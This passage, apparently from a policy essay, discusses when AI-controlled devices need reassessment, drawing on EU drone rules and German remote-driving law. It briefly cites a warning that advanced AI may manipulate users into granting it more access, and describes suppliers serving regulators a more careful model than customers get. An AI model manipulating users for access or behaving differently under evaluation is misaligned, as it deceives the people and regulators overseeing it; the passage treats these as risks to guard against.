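Replacing the model should be the first trigger for a new assessment. Kaptein and colleagues would store a *hash*, a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition, and compare it with the running version at the start of each task. This would reveal a changed prompt or a new tool. But if the operator rents the model, the definition may contain only the model's name, and the supplier could change the model without changing the hash. The supplier would therefore have to give notice of such changes.

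A short test could determine whether the deployment needs a full assessment. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would take 300 clean trials, and showing one below 0.1% would take 3,000. At two minutes per trial, 3,000 trials on a real robot would take 100 hours. Simulation would be faster, but it could miss problems that appear only on real hardware.

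The second trigger should be fleet growth. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single interaction or a year of them. Suppose the home hub's model wrongly opens the door once in a million commands, and each hub handles four commands a day. A single household then has about a 0.15% chance of a wrong opening each year. A fleet of 10,000 hubs would have about 15 wrong openings a year, even if no hub had become less reliable. If the faults had a shared cause, many of these openings could happen on the same night, as the fleet calculation showed.

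An authority could require a new assessment each time a fleet grew tenfold, for example at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 devices. *How are AI agents used?* notes that a failure in a widely used model can spread to every agent built on it, so the relevant fleet may include competitors' products. A maker can count only its own devices, so makers would have to report their numbers to the authority, which could add them up for each AI model. Counting this way would also stop a maker from avoiding a new assessment by selling the same hub under two brands.

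### What drone law does with weight

EU drone law already covers more than the aircraft. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), as amended, defines an unmanned aircraft system as the aircraft and its "control and monitoring unit", the equipment for controlling it remotely. This equipment can include software that isn't on board, so a remote AI model that flew a drone would probably be part of the system.

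Many of the tiers still depend heavily on the aircraft. A class C0 drone must weigh less than 250 grams, and a C2 drone less than 4 kilograms. A C1 drone must either weigh less than 900 grams or transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a crash. All three classes have a height limit, and C0 and C1 drones are also limited to 19 metres per second. If a C1 drone or an untethered C2 drone loses its control link, it must recover the link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

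Drone regulation also depends on use. CAA's *Article 4 ‘Open’ category of UAS operations*, the UK aviation authority's copy of the EU text, limits the least regulated category to drones under 25 kilograms, which the pilot must generally keep in sight and at a safe distance from people. A drone designed to carry passengers needs certification whatever its weight.

Defining the whole system still leaves open which of its features should set the tier. Weight is a reasonable choice for a drone because it is easy to measure and a heavier drone does more damage when it falls, whoever is flying it. But weight is a poor guide to other harms, such as the loss of privacy when a drone carries a camera. The threshold is also open to dispute. DroneXL (2026) reports that the EU's aviation safety agency has proposed lowering the weight limit for registration and training from 250 grams to 100, which would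 extend those requirements to nearly every camera drone in Europe.

The comparison with AI fails where the drone rules rely on a human pilot. The regulation defines a remote pilot as a natural person who, when the drone flies automatically, monitors it and can change its course at any time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) calls a flight "autonomous" if the pilot can't intervene. The product classes require a drone that a competent pilot can control safely, so they leave the pilot's skill to other rules. Manufacturers may update a drone's software only if the drone still complies with the product rules. But a drone with a new AI model could meet every limit on weight, speed and height and still be much worse at avoiding people.

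### What Germany requires of remote drivers

German law goes further in approving remote operation. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on December 1, 2025, lets people drive cars from a control station. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* describes a Berlin car-sharing company that will deliver cars to customers this way.

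The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, its onboard equipment and the control station as one system. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, must report any later change to that system, and the vehicle may not return to public roads until the authority consents. Each vehicle needs its own permit, and an application for identical vehicles must state how many there are.

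They also require strong local limits. The car may not exceed 80 kilometres per hour under remote control. If the connection fails, it must bring itself to a safe stop without endangering others. It also needs an emergency braking system that is functionally separate from the system that performs this stop.

The rule on delay would transfer well to AI. The camera image and the driver's command may together take up to 0.2 seconds to arrive. If the delay *t* is longer, the permitted speed falls so that the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

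new speed = old speed × 0.2/*t*

When a remotely driven vehicle is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces its permitted speed to 40 kilometres per hour. The control station displays the new limit, and the driver must slow down. A warehouse robot could measure the delay and slow itself down without identifying the model steering it.

The comparison with AI also fails here, because AI models have no equivalent of a driving licence. A remote driver must be a person who is at least 21, has held a licence for three years and has had special training. The control station must check that the driver is present and attentive. The authority can therefore test the equipment and rely on an established system for judging drivers.

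An AI model does the driver's job but is delivered as software. Under German law, a company has to notify the local authority when it hires a new driver, but it needs consent to change the equipment. If the law treated a new model as a new driver, a company could switch models with too little testing. If it treated the model as equipment, each update could take the whole fleet off the road until the authority had examined the update.

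A remote driver may also steer only one vehicle at a time. This rule limits how far one person's mistake can spread, but applied to AI, it would forbid the warehouse from running forty robots with one model. A limit on fleet size or a staged rollout would be more practical.

The ordinance expires at the end of November 2030. Until then, keepers must have independent researchers evaluate the effects on road safety, with yearly interim reports and a final report after 36 months. The same requirement would be useful for remotely steered robots, given the lack of data on injuries.

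### Lamps, trade secrets and foreign servers

Under the severity-first rule, a lamp that can only turn on and off stays in Tier 1, which answers the objection that rating the model would make every connected lamp high-risk. The objection does hold if the higher grade determines the tier. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* also recommends a lighter touch for low-risk systems.

The lamp must really be that limited, though. If it stores the home's Wi-Fi password, someone who takes control of it may be able to reach the door lock. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also warns that advanced AI systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. An assessor should therefore grade what the endpoint can reach in practice as well as its advertised function.

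Providers would also have a reason to understate the risk of their own products, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider could collect very little data, observe no failures and estimate the probability of harm as zero. Basing the grade on the upper end of the plausible range for that probability would remove the incentive. After ten trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, so the provider would have to test more to get a lower risk grade.

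The rating needs test results for a type of device, not the model's numerical settings or training data, which suppliers may object to revealing because they are trade secrets. An outside body could test the model privately, as Feng and colleagues propose, and publish only the grade. Makers could report fleet sizes in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 9,999 devices, which would be enough for the tenfold trigger and reveal less about their sales.

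An authority may still need more detail after an accident. In Germany, the motor transport authority can require a vehicle's keeper to provide access to software and algorithms. A similar rule would work poorly for a warehouse that rents its model, because the warehouse can't grant access it doesn't have. The rule would also have to cover the supplier, or the warehouse would need a contract that guaranteed access.

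Inspection is harder if the model runs abroad. Germany avoids this problem for remote driving by requiring both the driver and the equipment to be in the country. A similar rule for AI would let inspectors visit the servers, but it would exclude suppliers without local servers, and visiting a server doesn't show how a model will behave.

An authority can test a model's behaviour over the internet. If the supplier refuses to cooperate or no one can produce adequate results, the authority could give the model grade 3 by default. The lamp would stay in Tier 1, while the maker of the home hub would have to choose another model, add a local limit or accept the duties of the top tier. A supplier could cheat by giving the authority a more careful version of the model than its customers get. The authority could make that harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts at times the supplier can't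 predict.
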